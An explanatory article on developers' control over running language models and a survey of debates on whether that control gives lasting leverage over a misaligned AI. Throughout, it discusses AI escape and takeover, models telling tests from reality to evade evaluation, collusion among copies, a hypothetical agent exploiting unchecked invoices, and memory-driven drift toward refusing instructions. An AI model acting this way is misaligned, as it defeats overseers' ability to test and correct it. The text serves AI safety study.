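# Developer control over when and how an AI model runs

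## How a language model is run and what its developer decides

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights, and in most deployed products these do not change as people use the model. To run the model, someone has to load the weights onto computers, supply a text, draw an output from the probabilities and decide whether to continue. The developer, meaning the organisation that holds the weights and runs the model, makes most of the decisions about when the model runs, what text it receives, what it keeps afterwards, how much computing it gets, how many times it runs on the same input and when it stops.

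AI safety researchers are interested in these choices because a model may turn out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with its developer's. Controlling how such a model runs might give the developer leverage, which is the ability to change what the model does or can achieve, whether or not the model would agree. Researchers disagree about how much leverage this control gives and how long it lasts. The answer depends partly on persistent memory, agents that work for weeks, and models that keep learning after release, and the effects of these are hard to judge without knowing what happens when a model runs.

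### One call

A call is one run of the model on one input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a call works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software outside the model, called the harness, first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for that call. In Codex, the context contains general instructions, a list of tools available to the model, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's message. Whoever runs the harness supplies nearly all of this. OpenAI's server puts the first parts in order and adds a system message, a highest-priority instruction whose content OpenAI controls.

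The server then converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. From the sequence of tokens the weights produce a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is a setting called the temperature. When it is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and larger values spread the probability more evenly. The software samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the weights again on the longer sequence to get the next one. The computation ends when the software draws a token that marks the end of the output, or when the output reaches a limit. Servers often keep intermediate results briefly to avoid recomputing them for a context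 that begins the same way. This cache saves time and money but adds no information to the context.

A model's input and output must together fit in its context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable model, of which at most 128,000 can be output.

### An agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test

A model cannot open a file itself, but it can request a tool by producing output in an agreed format. The harness carries out or refuses the request, depending on its settings, then adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A model that runs in such a loop, with tools and towards a goal, is an agent. The loop ends when the model outputs a message for the user without a tool request.

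In Bolin's worked example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project. Suppose the user also wants the project's tests run afterwards.

The first call returns the reasoning the model generated before acting and a request to run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command on the user's machine and adds the reasoning, the request and the file's text to its list. The file on disk has not changed. The new state is that list, which the harness holds. Codex sends the whole list again with the next call, so that call does not depend on anything OpenAI has stored. The user could cut lines from the file's text before it goes back, or replace it, and the second call would contain no other copy to compare it with. The reasoning is the one item the user cannot rewrite at will, because it comes back encrypted,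 with a short readable summary.

The second call yields a request to change the file. The harness checks whether the agent has permission to write to the folder, and may ask the user to approve the command. If the edit goes through, the diagram is saved to disk and remains there after the user deletes the conversation. Anyone with access to the folder can alter it, as can a later run of the same agent. As Bolin points out, the main output of a coding agent is often the code it writes on the machine, not its closing message. So even an agent without a memory feature can leave files that a later run will read.

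In the third step, the harness runs the tests and appends their report to the history. If a test fails, the next output may contain a request for another edit, and the user may prefer to stop there. If all the tests pass, the last call produces a sentence such as "I added a diagram" with no tool request, and control returns to the user. The run leaves behind the history in the harness, the changed file, anything the tests wrote to disk, and any records the server keeps.

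### The five decisions

Somebody outside the model made a choice at every point in this trace, and these choices fall into five kinds. People usually explain why they might give leverage over the model by comparing it with a human employee, whom no manager can reset, copy or halt.

1. What carries over between calls. A person who sat a test on Monday remembers it on Tuesday. A stateless model, one that keeps nothing from call to call unless the harness supplies it again, starts Tuesday exactly as it started Monday. A plan formed in one task has no way into the next unless something stored it, though the edited README shows how easily something can.

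2. What enters the context. Apart from what training left in the weights, the context is all the information the model has about its situation. The developer can stage an invented scenario, hold back a fact, or put words into the model's own earlier messages. Customers can do this last thing too: according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, earlier replies in a conversation need not have come from Claude. An employee would remember what they had said, and could telephone somebody to check the rest.

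3. How much computing the model gets. A cap on tokens limits how long a model can reason before it acts, and a cap on machines limits how many copies run at once. An employee goes on thinking on the train home. Between calls a model computes nothing.

4. How outputs are sampled. The developer can run one context thousands of times and look for rare behaviour. If an action has probability $p$ on each draw, then $n$ independent draws show it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so 3,000 draws have about a 95% chance of exposing something that happens once in a thousand. If a manager puts the same question to an employee 3,000 times, the employee notices.

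5. When the run stops. The developer can end a run between one token and the next, keep the record, and resume from it later or never. An employee who has been sent home still knows what they know, and can take it to a lawyer or a competitor.

All of this assumes that the developer has this control, which depends on where the state is stored and who runs the software.

### Where the conversation sits

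Codex keeps the history on the user's side. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes this arrangement, in which each request is "independent and stateless" and the customer adds earlier messages by hand. OpenAI also offers to store the history itself. The customer then sends only the identifier of the previous response, or of a conversation object that can be used across many sessions and devices. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default and puts no such limit on the items in a conversation object. The customer can still change the instructions at every call because, according to OpenAI's *Compact a response*, they do not carry over from one linked response to the next.

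Anthropic's basic interface is also stateless, so the customer resends everything with each request. A test feature listed under November 2 in the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) lets the server hold the conversation, though a thread expires five minutes after its last request. For Anthropic's hosted agents, Anthropic stores the event history on its own servers, and the customer can fetch it, send new instructions during a run, or interrupt the run, according to the *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Anthropic also runs the harness, which records each model call, tool call and result in an append-only log. Anyone with the log can reconstruct the whole run, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*.

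A customer who keeps the history can rewrite it, and the developer sees only the version the customer sends. If the developer stores the history instead, it has its own copy to inspect.

Reasoning fits neither arrangement neatly, because the customer may store it without being able to read it. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that each block of Claude's reasoning carries a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full text. Any readable version is a summary that a different model writes, and no setting returns the original. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna searched the session logs on his own disk for the reasoning and found a 600-character signature but no text. OpenAI works similarly. Bolin writes that, for customers who refuse to let OpenAI store their data, the company keeps the decryption key but not the data.

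When a long conversation approaches the limit of the context window, Codex has the server compact the history and receives a shorter list, in which another encrypted item replaces part of the history. Customers can store these items and send them back, but cannot inspect them or translate them for another company's model, according to *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*. Mozilla.ai, which published that criticism, is building a rival tool, but its factual claims match OpenAI's own description of the items.

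Until recently, customers could still edit everything around the sealed reasoning, but Anthropic has begun to prevent this. On its newest models, the server checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails, unless the customer has agreed to let the server drop the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, which a competitor could then use to train a copy. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on several slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. This takes part of the second decision away from customers but does not constrain Anthropic, which holds the key and runs the check.

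### Agents that sleep

The README task might take a minute, but other tasks last for weeks and consist mostly of waiting. *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) shows how to use Google's toolkit to build an agent that takes a new employee through two weeks of onboarding. The agent sends a welcome packet, waits days for signatures, has a second agent create accounts, waits again for a laptop to arrive, and sends a schedule for the first day. No model needs to run during the waits. A database stores the employee's details and which of the six steps the agent has reached, and the harness writes these into the instructions when the agent resumes. Saboo and Dong prefer this to replaying the whole conversation, partly because a model that resumes after three days with an enormous transcript will often hallucinate approvals.

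*Long-running agents*, a guide from the hosting company Cloudflare, describes an agent as existing continuously but running intermittently. When an agent shuts down, it keeps its saved state and schedules but loses variables in working memory, running timers and half-finished requests. A web request, an email, a call from another agent or an alarm the agent set earlier will wake it. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, about 100 are running at any moment.

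*Always-On Agents*, a survey of such systems by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction. It defines an agent as "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state from before the current task, whether or not it runs every second. An episodic agent, by contrast, discards everything when a task ends, so its past doesn't affect later tasks. The saved state can include permissions and credentials as well as memories, and it carries its own risks.

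This complicates the fifth decision because killing the process does not permanently stop a sleeping agent. On Cloudflare's platform, the agent restarts at the next event with its saved state intact. Stopping it for good also requires canceling its schedules and deleting or locking its stored data.

### Who holds the controls

The developer can hold all five controls when it runs the model itself, in testing or in its own products. A customer who calls the model over an interface gets some of them and sets them separately for each call. Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists settings that include the instructions, the tools, a maximum number of output tokens, strings of text that end the output when they appear, and five levels of effort. The token maximum is a strict limit, while Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance". On some models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the customer cannot turn reasoning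 off.

Customers have most visibly lost control over sampling. Recent Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, and under the interface version of October 21, 2026, every Claude model rejects any request that sets a temperature. OpenAI also refuses the setting for GPT-6 Astra, according to LiteLLM's *GPT-6 Astra*, the notes of a third-party tool that passes calls to many developers' models. Customers can still repeat a call as often as they are willing to pay for it, so they keep the part of the fourth decision that helps find rare behaviour.

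The developer also decides whether a customer can keep using the model. Since October 2026, businesses that resell access to Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for, so that Anthropic can restrict or ban that customer without affecting the others. Anthropic can also withdraw a model from everyone, as it plans to do with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. OpenAI lists monitoring for misalignment among its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

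A developer that has released a model's weights, however, takes no part in runs on other people's machines and cannot stop them. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code Level* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an option that makes the same Codex harness send its calls to the user's own machine instead of to OpenAI. Whoever runs the model there can choose the temperature, edit the history without any check, and let the agent run for as long as the hardware lasts. They can also read the model's reasoning. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* shows that the interface specification for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, has a field for the reasoning in clear text.

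## The view that control over running a model is a lasting advantage

Some researchers expect these controls to keep giving developers an advantage even as models become much more capable. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose conclude that developers can influence an AI in many ways that nobody can influence a person. K. Eric Drexler notes that people mostly ask AI systems for a piece of work with a deadline and a budget. He argues that AI could become extremely capable while still working this way, without any single system lasting long enough to pursue its own plans.

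### AIs compared with people

Pope, then at Oregon State University, compared controlling AIs with controlling people in a 2023 written debate on whether to pause AI development. He divided methods of control into prompting, training and direct intervention in another's thinking. He counts offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals as prompting, so people prompt each other constantly. Prompting works better on an AI, he argued, because the developer controls everything the AI perceives and can try many prompts without the AI knowing about the others. Often the developer can also use the AI's internal computations to search for the text that will influence it most. The developer loses nothing by lying to the AI, whereas a manager who tries to bluff an employee and fails loses some of that employee's trust.

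People have few ways to intervene directly in how another person thinks. Pope's example is getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable. Researchers, however, routinely change an AI's internal computations, and the AI has no legal rights it could use to resist.

His claim about research bears most on whether the advantage lasts. He said that after each experiment, a researcher can restore an AI to its exact original state and run a different experiment without interference from the first. Belrose and Pope repeated the point later in 2023 in their essay "AI is easy to control", and added that resetting the AI's "memories" prevents it from adapting to what the researchers do. Byrnes (2023) quotes the passage about memories in a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

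Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding model does worse work when its instructions mention that nobody will review the result. A human programmer would remember the first trial during the second. With a stateless model, the developer can prepare two contexts that differ by one sentence and run each of them 1,000 times. Say the model skips a required test in 8% of runs with the sentence and 5% without it. The difference is three percentage points, and its standard error is

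$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nothing else differed between the two sets of runs, which leaves the sentence as the cause. Belrose and Pope call such experiments "perfectly reproducible". That is true of the starting state but not of each output, because sampling is random.

Copying makes the results cheap to apply. Pope imagines a process that costs $50 million and gives perfect control over its subject. Using it on one human would make no economic sense, but using it on an AI would cover every copy, which comes to $50 each if a million copies are in use. He adds that experiments on even the largest models of the time cost a fraction of what experiments on humans cost. Researchers can also say openly that they study how to control AI, he argues, while people who study how to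 control humans have to call it marketing. For these reasons, he expects control over AIs to improve much faster than control over people.

One objection is that humans share many values and have had thousands of years to practise controlling each other. Pope largely accepts this, but he thought it plausible that AIs in 2023 were already about as controllable as humans. He pointed out that GPT-4 spent nearly all its time working for OpenAI for free, which few people would do. But GPT-4 could hardly have done otherwise, so its behaviour is weak evidence about a model that could.

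Much of Belrose and Pope's confidence comes from developers' control over training, which is separate from control over running the model. They argue that developers can observe and adjust everything inside an AI, and that if the AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, would tend to repurpose the circuitry behind the plan for more useful work. Pope also stresses that developers choose the training data and decide which actions to reward. If these claims are right, a developer is unlikely to end up with a misaligned model. The claims about resetting, copying and staging matter most if training has failed, because they describe what a developer can do with a misaligned model.

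Replying to Byrnes, Belrose wrote that the essay's arguments hold as long as developers use some method that adjusts the AI's internals directly. Even if developers had only prompting, leaving just the second group of claims, she thought they would be in a better position than with humans because they can run many controlled experiments. That seems right, but it is a modest claim, because people don't control each other very reliably and a human employee can do less damage than a very capable AI.

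Belrose and Pope say the advantage will last. They expect even superhuman AI to remain much more controllable than humans "for the foreseeable future", because each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next. Control at run time supports only part of this argument. It lets a developer have an older model read every output of a newer one before anyone acts on it. But whether the older model would recognise subtle sabotage depends on the gap in ability between them, which being able to switch a model off does not narrow.

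Pope made the comparison mainly to warn that AIs which obey whoever runs them, and which only rich organisations can afford to build, could concentrate power to a degree no society has seen before. He also says that a model is still under control when a user jailbreaks it, meaning prompts it to break its developer's rules, but that it usually follows whichever party acted on it last. On this reading, a developer's leverage comes from running the model and lasts only as long as the developer runs it.

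### Work that ends

Experiments help a developer find out what a model would do, and Drexler proposes arranging the work so that less depends on what it would do. He set out this proposal in a talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), and in a report of the same title (2019) for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from what AI systems do in practice, which is to perform tasks for people "in bounded time with bounded resources", whereas most earlier writing about very advanced AI had imagined a single rational agent with goals about the world. He calls the long-run result comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that between them can do any task, including developing new systems. The collection would be as general as one all-purpose agent, but no system in it would need a goal that outlasts its task.

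Drexler's main example is translation. Translation improves with knowledge of chemistry, history and what motivates people, so there is good reason to give a translation system superhuman knowledge of the world. Drexler doesn't consider such a system an agent, however much knowledge it contains, because it is still a mathematical function that receives one string of characters and returns another. He also separates learning from competence. An expert who could no longer learn could still solve hard problems, and developers can likewise finish training a system before anyone uses it.

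Many useful services are agents by Drexler's definition, since they plan, pursue goals and act on the world. A self-driving car is one, but its goal is limited to driving. For larger decisions, he expects AI planners to give people options. His deliberately hard example is a military leadership that wants superhuman strategic plans. The leaders could ask for several plans, each with a different balance between the effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion, and then choose one. He argues that they wouldn't want to hand over their power, and that strategy unfolds slowly enough to leave them time to decide. In the report, he claims more generally that competition gives people little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems.

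The end of a task matters because of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both would help it later. Drexler answers that not every goal has this effect. A system whose goal is to finish a translation by noon has no use for a larger computer next year. If its developer also counts resource use against its performance, gathering more resources makes that performance worse.

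This answer is about goals, and it assumes that training produced a system with no goals beyond its current task. A misaligned model might have longer-term goals anyway. Limits on running the model could still help, because they remove the means of carrying out a long plan. To carry out a plan over a year, a model needs a record of its progress and some way to keep what it has gained. If the harness discards the context, cancels the credentials and deletes the working files whenever a task ends, the next run might arrive at the same plan, since it uses the same weights, but it would have no record of earlier runs' steps and nothing to build on. The model would have to do any harm within a single task, using what that task supplies.

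### Designing a drug in short tasks

Drexler discusses engineering design because large projects seem to need an agent that stays with them. He grants that AI design systems fit the classic picture of a dangerous agent, but argues that high-level design consists of distinct subtasks that don't resemble agents, and that real projects favour dividing the work even more finely.

Drug design is a case where the division is fairly easy to picture. Suppose a company wants a pill that blocks a protein involved in some disease. It might divide the work like this, with invented figures:

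| Task | Input | Limits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Published papers on the disease | 4 hours, read-only access | 20 proteins, ranked, with reasons |
| Propose molecules | The shape of the protein the scientists picked | 12 hours on 100 processors, no network | 10,000 candidate molecules |
| Screen them | The candidates | 6 hours, no network | Predicted strength and toxicity of each |
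| Plan the chemistry | 50 candidates the chemists picked | 2 hours, no network | A recipe for each |
| Interpret the tests | The laboratory's measurements | 1 hour, no network | Suggested changes to the molecule |

The company's scientists read each output and decide what to request next. After the last task they may return to the second with a revised description, such as one for a molecule that the liver breaks down more slowly, and repeat the cycle thirty times over three years. The company records what it learns in its tables of molecules and measurements. No model has to run between tasks, and each run receives only the rows it needs. Drexler regards human oversight of such work as a source of value rather than an obstacle. Somebody has to decide how many side effects are acceptable in exchange for a stronger drug, and the company would probably want its own people to do that even if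 it trusted the model completely.

Suppose the model that proposes molecules is misaligned and would use money and computers for some purpose of its own if it could get them. It has twelve hours, no network and a single output, a list of molecules. It could include a slow poison, but to hurt anyone, the poison would have to get past the screening model, the chemists and the laboratory's safety tests, and the run would end long before the result was known. A single agent that managed the whole project for three years would also have a budget, an email account, its own notes and regular dealings with suppliers. It could do excellent work for two years while learning which invoices nobody checks, then exploit that in the third.

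Drexler's report presents bounded services partly as a description of how people already develop AI and partly as advice. He acknowledges that dividing the work this way would reduce the difficulty of controlling powerful agents but not remove it. The same services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and he says the conditions that keep a system of services from behaving like an agent need further study. In the talk, he says that a system trained to make as much money as possible, with full internet access and no checks, leads to "some nasty scenarios".

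### After language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he thought the general picture fitted well, although the technology was very different from anything he had expected.

Drexler had imagined specialised systems, each built for its own service. Instead, developers built one kind of model that could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, depending on the prompt. He thought this partly supported his view, because a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role. But he had also argued that a single all-purpose agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services, and he conceded that language models undercut that argument "significantly (but not decisively)". General agents now seemed easier to build than he had expected,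 and he thought people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable or safer than an equally capable set of task-focused systems.

Language models only partly reassured him. He thinks they have no goals of their own, but with the right prompt one will play an AI that plans to conquer the world, and a model playing that role can do real harm. He also thinks it is a mistake to expect a drive for survival in every intelligent system, because AI systems, unlike living things, only have to perform their tasks well. But he saw a slower pressure towards agents. More capable systems attract more demand and run in more copies, and over time, he wrote, this selection favours more agent-like behaviour. He added that AI evolution can be fast.

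In the drug project, the proposing model and the screening model might now be the same weights with different instructions. If training left a flaw in the weights, both would have it. Drexler answers that developers can make models differ through further training and prompting, and that communication among models and persistent memory are "strictly optional". This is correct about the technology, since a harness can leave both out. But many developers include memory because customers want it. Google's two-week onboarding agent has a bounded task in Drexler's sense, but it keeps its state for the full two weeks.

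### What has to be true

The view depends on four assumptions: that developers can divide valuable work into tasks, that the state passed between tasks stays readable, that separate instances of a model don't share a plan, and that developers keep the controls. If one fails, developers may still have some leverage, but less than Pope, Belrose and Drexler expect.

The drug project divides well because its results fit in tables. Other work depends on knowledge that nobody writes down. A programmer who has spent a week on a fault in a large system remembers dozens of things that didn't work, while a fresh run has only the ones in its notes. If one long-running agent finishes such a job much faster, a company that insists on short tasks as a precaution loses time, and its competitors may not take the same precaution. Drexler's claim that real work favours fine division is partly a prediction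 about costs, so it could hold for chemistry but not for software.

Readable state matters because it lets people check what passes from one task to the next. A table of molecules is easy to check, but notes that a model writes for its own later use are harder, since a reader can understand every sentence and still not see what the notes will cause the next run to do. Changed weights are not readable in any ordinary sense. Byrnes raises this last case against the claim about clean experiments, arguing that an AI that learns as it goes becomes a different system from the one researchers tested just by reading the morning newspaper. Belrose replies that researchers can include the learning in the experiment.

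The assumption about shared plans is easy to underestimate, because instances can coordinate without exchanging messages. If a thousand copies of one model would each decide to overlook the same kind of flaw when given the same kind of report, they behave as though they had agreed to do so. Drexler maintains that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. He would use systems that differ in knowledge, abilities and roles. Some would compete to propose solutions and others to find faults, and the critics would have no memory of earlier rounds. A developer can arrange all of this at run time, except for some of the differences between systems, which may have to come from training.

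The other assumptions depend on the last one. In the discussion of his essay, Pope granted that an AI might escape and copy itself across the internet, and that this counts against his view, but he thought the many points in favour of control outweighed it. This weighing is flawed because most of those points hold only while the developer runs the model, and an escaped copy would be as far outside the developer's control as a model whose weights had been released.

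## The view that the advantage is temporary

People who expect the advantage to be temporary give two reasons, which they often conflate. One is that developers will give up the controls, because AI is more useful when it remembers, keeps running and keeps learning. The other is that the controls would fail against a much more capable AI even if developers kept all of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make both arguments in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the page *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they answer under two headings, "They won't" and "It wouldn't work if they did". A law requiring companies to keep their controls could address the first problem, but if the controls don't work on a sufficiently capable AI, the law would help only until somebody built one.

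### Useful agents remember

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Seth Herd asks how employable a knowledgeable, skilled person would be if they could never learn anything new, as happens in a very rare kind of amnesia. Such a person could do simple office work by following written instructions. But even in data entry, workers do better as they learn which errors recur, and a colleague only has to tell them once that two fields often get swapped. For the person with amnesia, someone has to write that warning into the instructions, along with everything else that might go wrong. Herd says that people who build AI agents have to do the same and reportedly find it maddening.

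Memory also saves computing. If an agent has worked out how to do something difficult, its owner doesn't want to pay for the same reasoning next week, or risk that it fails the second time. Herd's argument from there goes roughly like this:

1. Agents that learn on the job will be worth much more than agents that can't.
2. Developers will therefore build agents that learn.
3. An agent that learns will sometimes form beliefs that change how it applies its values.
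4. It is hard to block those beliefs without also blocking useful ones.

He concludes that an agent's behaviour can move away from whatever its developer trained and tested.

Most of what an agent learns is harmless, such as which folder the reports go in. But suppose an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that AI agents are a kind of person, and stores that conclusion. Its values haven't changed, but they now apply to AI agents too, so following an instruction to delete another agent might count as harm. Herd compares this to a child who finds out where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

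His evidence that this already happens is thin, as he admits. He mentions reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, which some people attribute to the product's memory feature. He also mentions long conversations between models that ended in extreme statements, with one group "plotting a revolution". He had not studied these reports closely or tried to reproduce them. If the conversations between models went as described, the drift happened inside a single context, so a developer could undo it by starting again. It would weaken the developer's position only if it carried over into the next run.

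The first two premises have held up better. In 2025 Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, and thought agents weren't yet competent enough to use one. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes memory that has since improved considerably. It treats the notes a model writes for later runs and the summaries it writes when its context fills up as the same thing, and reports that leading developers already optimise for it.

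On the fourth premise, Herd calls the separation difficult rather than impossible, and he has proposed reviewing an agent's reasoning to keep it from learning the wrong things. He adds that researchers could study the problem immediately by giving agents memory in text-based virtual worlds, where their competence doesn't matter. His argument shows that the results of a test before release may not apply to the agent a year later, but not that the developer can no longer clear the agent's memory. By then, though, the memory may be much of what the customer is paying for, and clearing it would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one. Developers could lose the advantage this way without deciding to give it up.

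### Learning as part of thinking

In his reply to Pope and Belrose, Byrnes goes further than Herd because he expects the most powerful AI to work differently from today's language models, and more like a brain. He says that if it turns out to be basically similar to today's models, many of Pope and Belrose's optimistic claims seem plausible to him.

When a person thinks about a hard scientific question for ten minutes, what they figure out in the first five changes their brain, and the next five depend on that change. Language models don't alter their weights while they reason. If an AI did, its developer couldn't just freeze the weights to keep it predictable, because that would also stop it from solving the problem. Controlling what the AI sees would also be less effective, since it could keep learning without new input. Byrnes points out that a person can lie in bed, stare into space and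 work out something important about string theory.

The argument is that powerful AI will have to learn as it thinks, and that the case for easy control relies on facts about systems that don't, so we can learn little about powerful AI from it. He wanted Pope and Belrose to say so openly, because people trying to build other kinds of AI were reading the essay as reassurance.

Belrose denied that the essay depended on AI resembling a language model. She proposed that researchers include this kind of learning in their experiments. She also argued that it is known to be unstable, and that the instability makes an AI less capable as well as less aligned. Byrnes would therefore, in her view, need a specific reason to think that it damages alignment more, and in ways that nobody would notice during testing. This is a fair demand, but Herd's example suggests a way to meet it. An agent could come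 to believe that AI agents are people without getting worse at its job, in which case its performance would not reveal the change.

### Somebody leaves the controls off

Byrnes also argues that even if there were a technically easy way to control AI, it might not save anyone. He assumes that some people will build powerful AI without using it, and that a sufficiently capable AI will escape human control if it badly wants some outcome and has weak habits of obedience. He concludes that closely supervised AIs and uncontrolled ones will exist at the same time.

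Byrnes gives many reasons why someone would build the uncontrolled kind. A person who badly wants better solar cells, or wants their country to win a war, may decide that the best way to succeed is to build an AI that wants the same thing just as badly. Others will come to think it unethical to make only AIs with no aspirations of their own, or will trust a safeguard that doesn't work. Some will do it to see what happens. The outcome then depends on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence. Byrnes leans towards pessimism. He says that reasonable people can disagree, but he doesn't think anyone who looks at this carefully can put the chance of a catastrophic takeover as low as 1%, the figure Pope and Belrose gave for human extinction.

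Belrose answered that their figure left out deliberate misuse. She also argued that good people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for thousands of years, so good AIs should be able to do the same with rogue ones. A reader offered the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans as counterexamples. These are serious objections because in both cases the people doing the harm were more powerful than those who would have stopped them. Belrose weakly expected defence to have an advantage over attack, mainly because power would become more centralised, but Pope had named concentrated power as a danger in its own right.

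Yudkowsky and Soares also point to competition between companies. They write that if one company constrained its AI so tightly that the AI had no freedom to act, the future would belong to an AI from someone more reckless. This follows only if the constraints put the careful company at a large disadvantage. A company slowed by a few per cent might not fall behind.

### Can short tasks keep up?

Drexler's proposal was meant to relieve this pressure by having a collection of short tasks do the same work as a long-running agent. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, and that a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe. But he doubted that it could compete with a unified agent,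 because services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, and weak services are hard to combine into a system that keeps up.

Ngo's example of work that doesn't divide well is his own essay. He had to work from an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, built up from conversations and reading, which kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass them to another that wrote the prose. A unified AI might well have separate parts, but he expected training to find better divisions than people could specify, or even understand. By contrast, the tables in the drug project described earlier are readable because people decided what should go in them.

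He also expected companies to take people out of the process. Once chief executives can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, companies have little reason to have them. In the drug project, this might begin with the chemists who pick 50 candidate molecules. If their picks are no better than the software's ranking, the company can save a week by sending the ranking straight to the next step. Once the company has done this at every step, it has the three-year agent it set out to avoid, perhaps with a goal like maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

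Drexler and Ngo disagree about whether people can prevent it. Something has to assign work to the services and follow a complicated plan for months, and Ngo suspects any system able to do this would be hard to keep bounded. He guesses Drexler would also build this overseer out of bounded services, which again raises the question of whether such a system can compete. Drexler expects AI services to make coordination and surveillance easier, so that governments with the political will could stop others from building open-ended agents. Ngo thinks people are generally bad at global coordination and that nobody should rely on it.

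Ngo had argued that if many services need the same abilities, combining them is more efficient, and developers did later build general models. But a general model can still do a four-hour task and stop, so his claim about long projects remains open.

### Tests on an AI that cannot yet escape

Suppose that developers resist all of this and keep models stateless, isolated and limited to short tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares still think they would lose control. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, "Before" is the period when an AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "After" begins once it could do so if it preferred to. Their argument has four premises:

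1. Developers can safely test only an AI that could not take over if it tried.
2. An AI that could take over would see options that none of the tested AIs really had.
3. Whether good behaviour carries over to that situation depends on a theory of how the AI thinks, which nobody can test there without taking the risk.
4. If the theory is wrong, nobody gets to correct it and try again.

So success in every earlier test would not be enough. They compare it to choosing a colleague, Bob, as dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well in the trial, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so the trial gives little evidence of how he will behave once he has an army.

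A developer can run a great many controlled experiments on a stateless model, but they measure the probability $p$ that a single draw shows some action only in the situation being tested. If a misaligned model would act only when it had a real chance of succeeding, and always knew when it did, then $p$ would be zero in every safe test, and no number of draws would reveal the action.

The developer can try to fool the model by staging an opportunity. Suppose the model mistakes a staged opportunity for a real one with probability $q$, and acts whenever it makes that mistake. Repetition then helps again, because even if $q$ is only one in a thousand, a few thousand independent scenarios would probably expose the model. In practice the scenarios are not fully independent, since the same people write them and tend to make the same mistakes. Still, the argument that tests reveal nothing holds only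 if the model is almost perfect at recognising them.

Soares expects a much more capable AI to be able to tell a test from the real world. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), posted as So8res, he asks readers to imagine being the AI and work out how they would tell the difference. His book's supplement offers some answers in *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*. For example, an AI could make a brilliant stock market trade and watch a billion human trades respond over the next day, which nobody could convincingly fake. The page also cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that GPT-5 "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested".

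The stock market example assumes that the AI can act in the world and watch what happens for a day. A stateless model on a short, isolated task can't do that, whether the task is real or staged, so it may have no good way to tell the two apart. An agent that works on the internet for weeks has far more evidence to use. This difference strengthens the case for run-time control as long as developers use that control.

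Yudkowsky and Soares have another reply, which applies however good the staging is. The AI that worries them is one that developers can't fool. Training a weaker AI to ignore a fake weapon is different from getting a stronger one to ignore a weapon it built and understands. Soares makes a similar point with Newtonian mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests but gives wrong answers near the speed of light. There were small warnings, such as an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, but they were easy to set aside given the theory's success.

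Pope replied to Soares's post within two hours, complaining that Soares, who had said he only skimmed the essay, had misread most of it. On the main point, Pope argued that human values are easy for an AI to learn and act on, so developers would have an aligned AI before they had one able to destroy civilisation. If he is right, the later AI would have nothing to hide, but his argument is about training rather than control at run time.

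### Would there be warnings?

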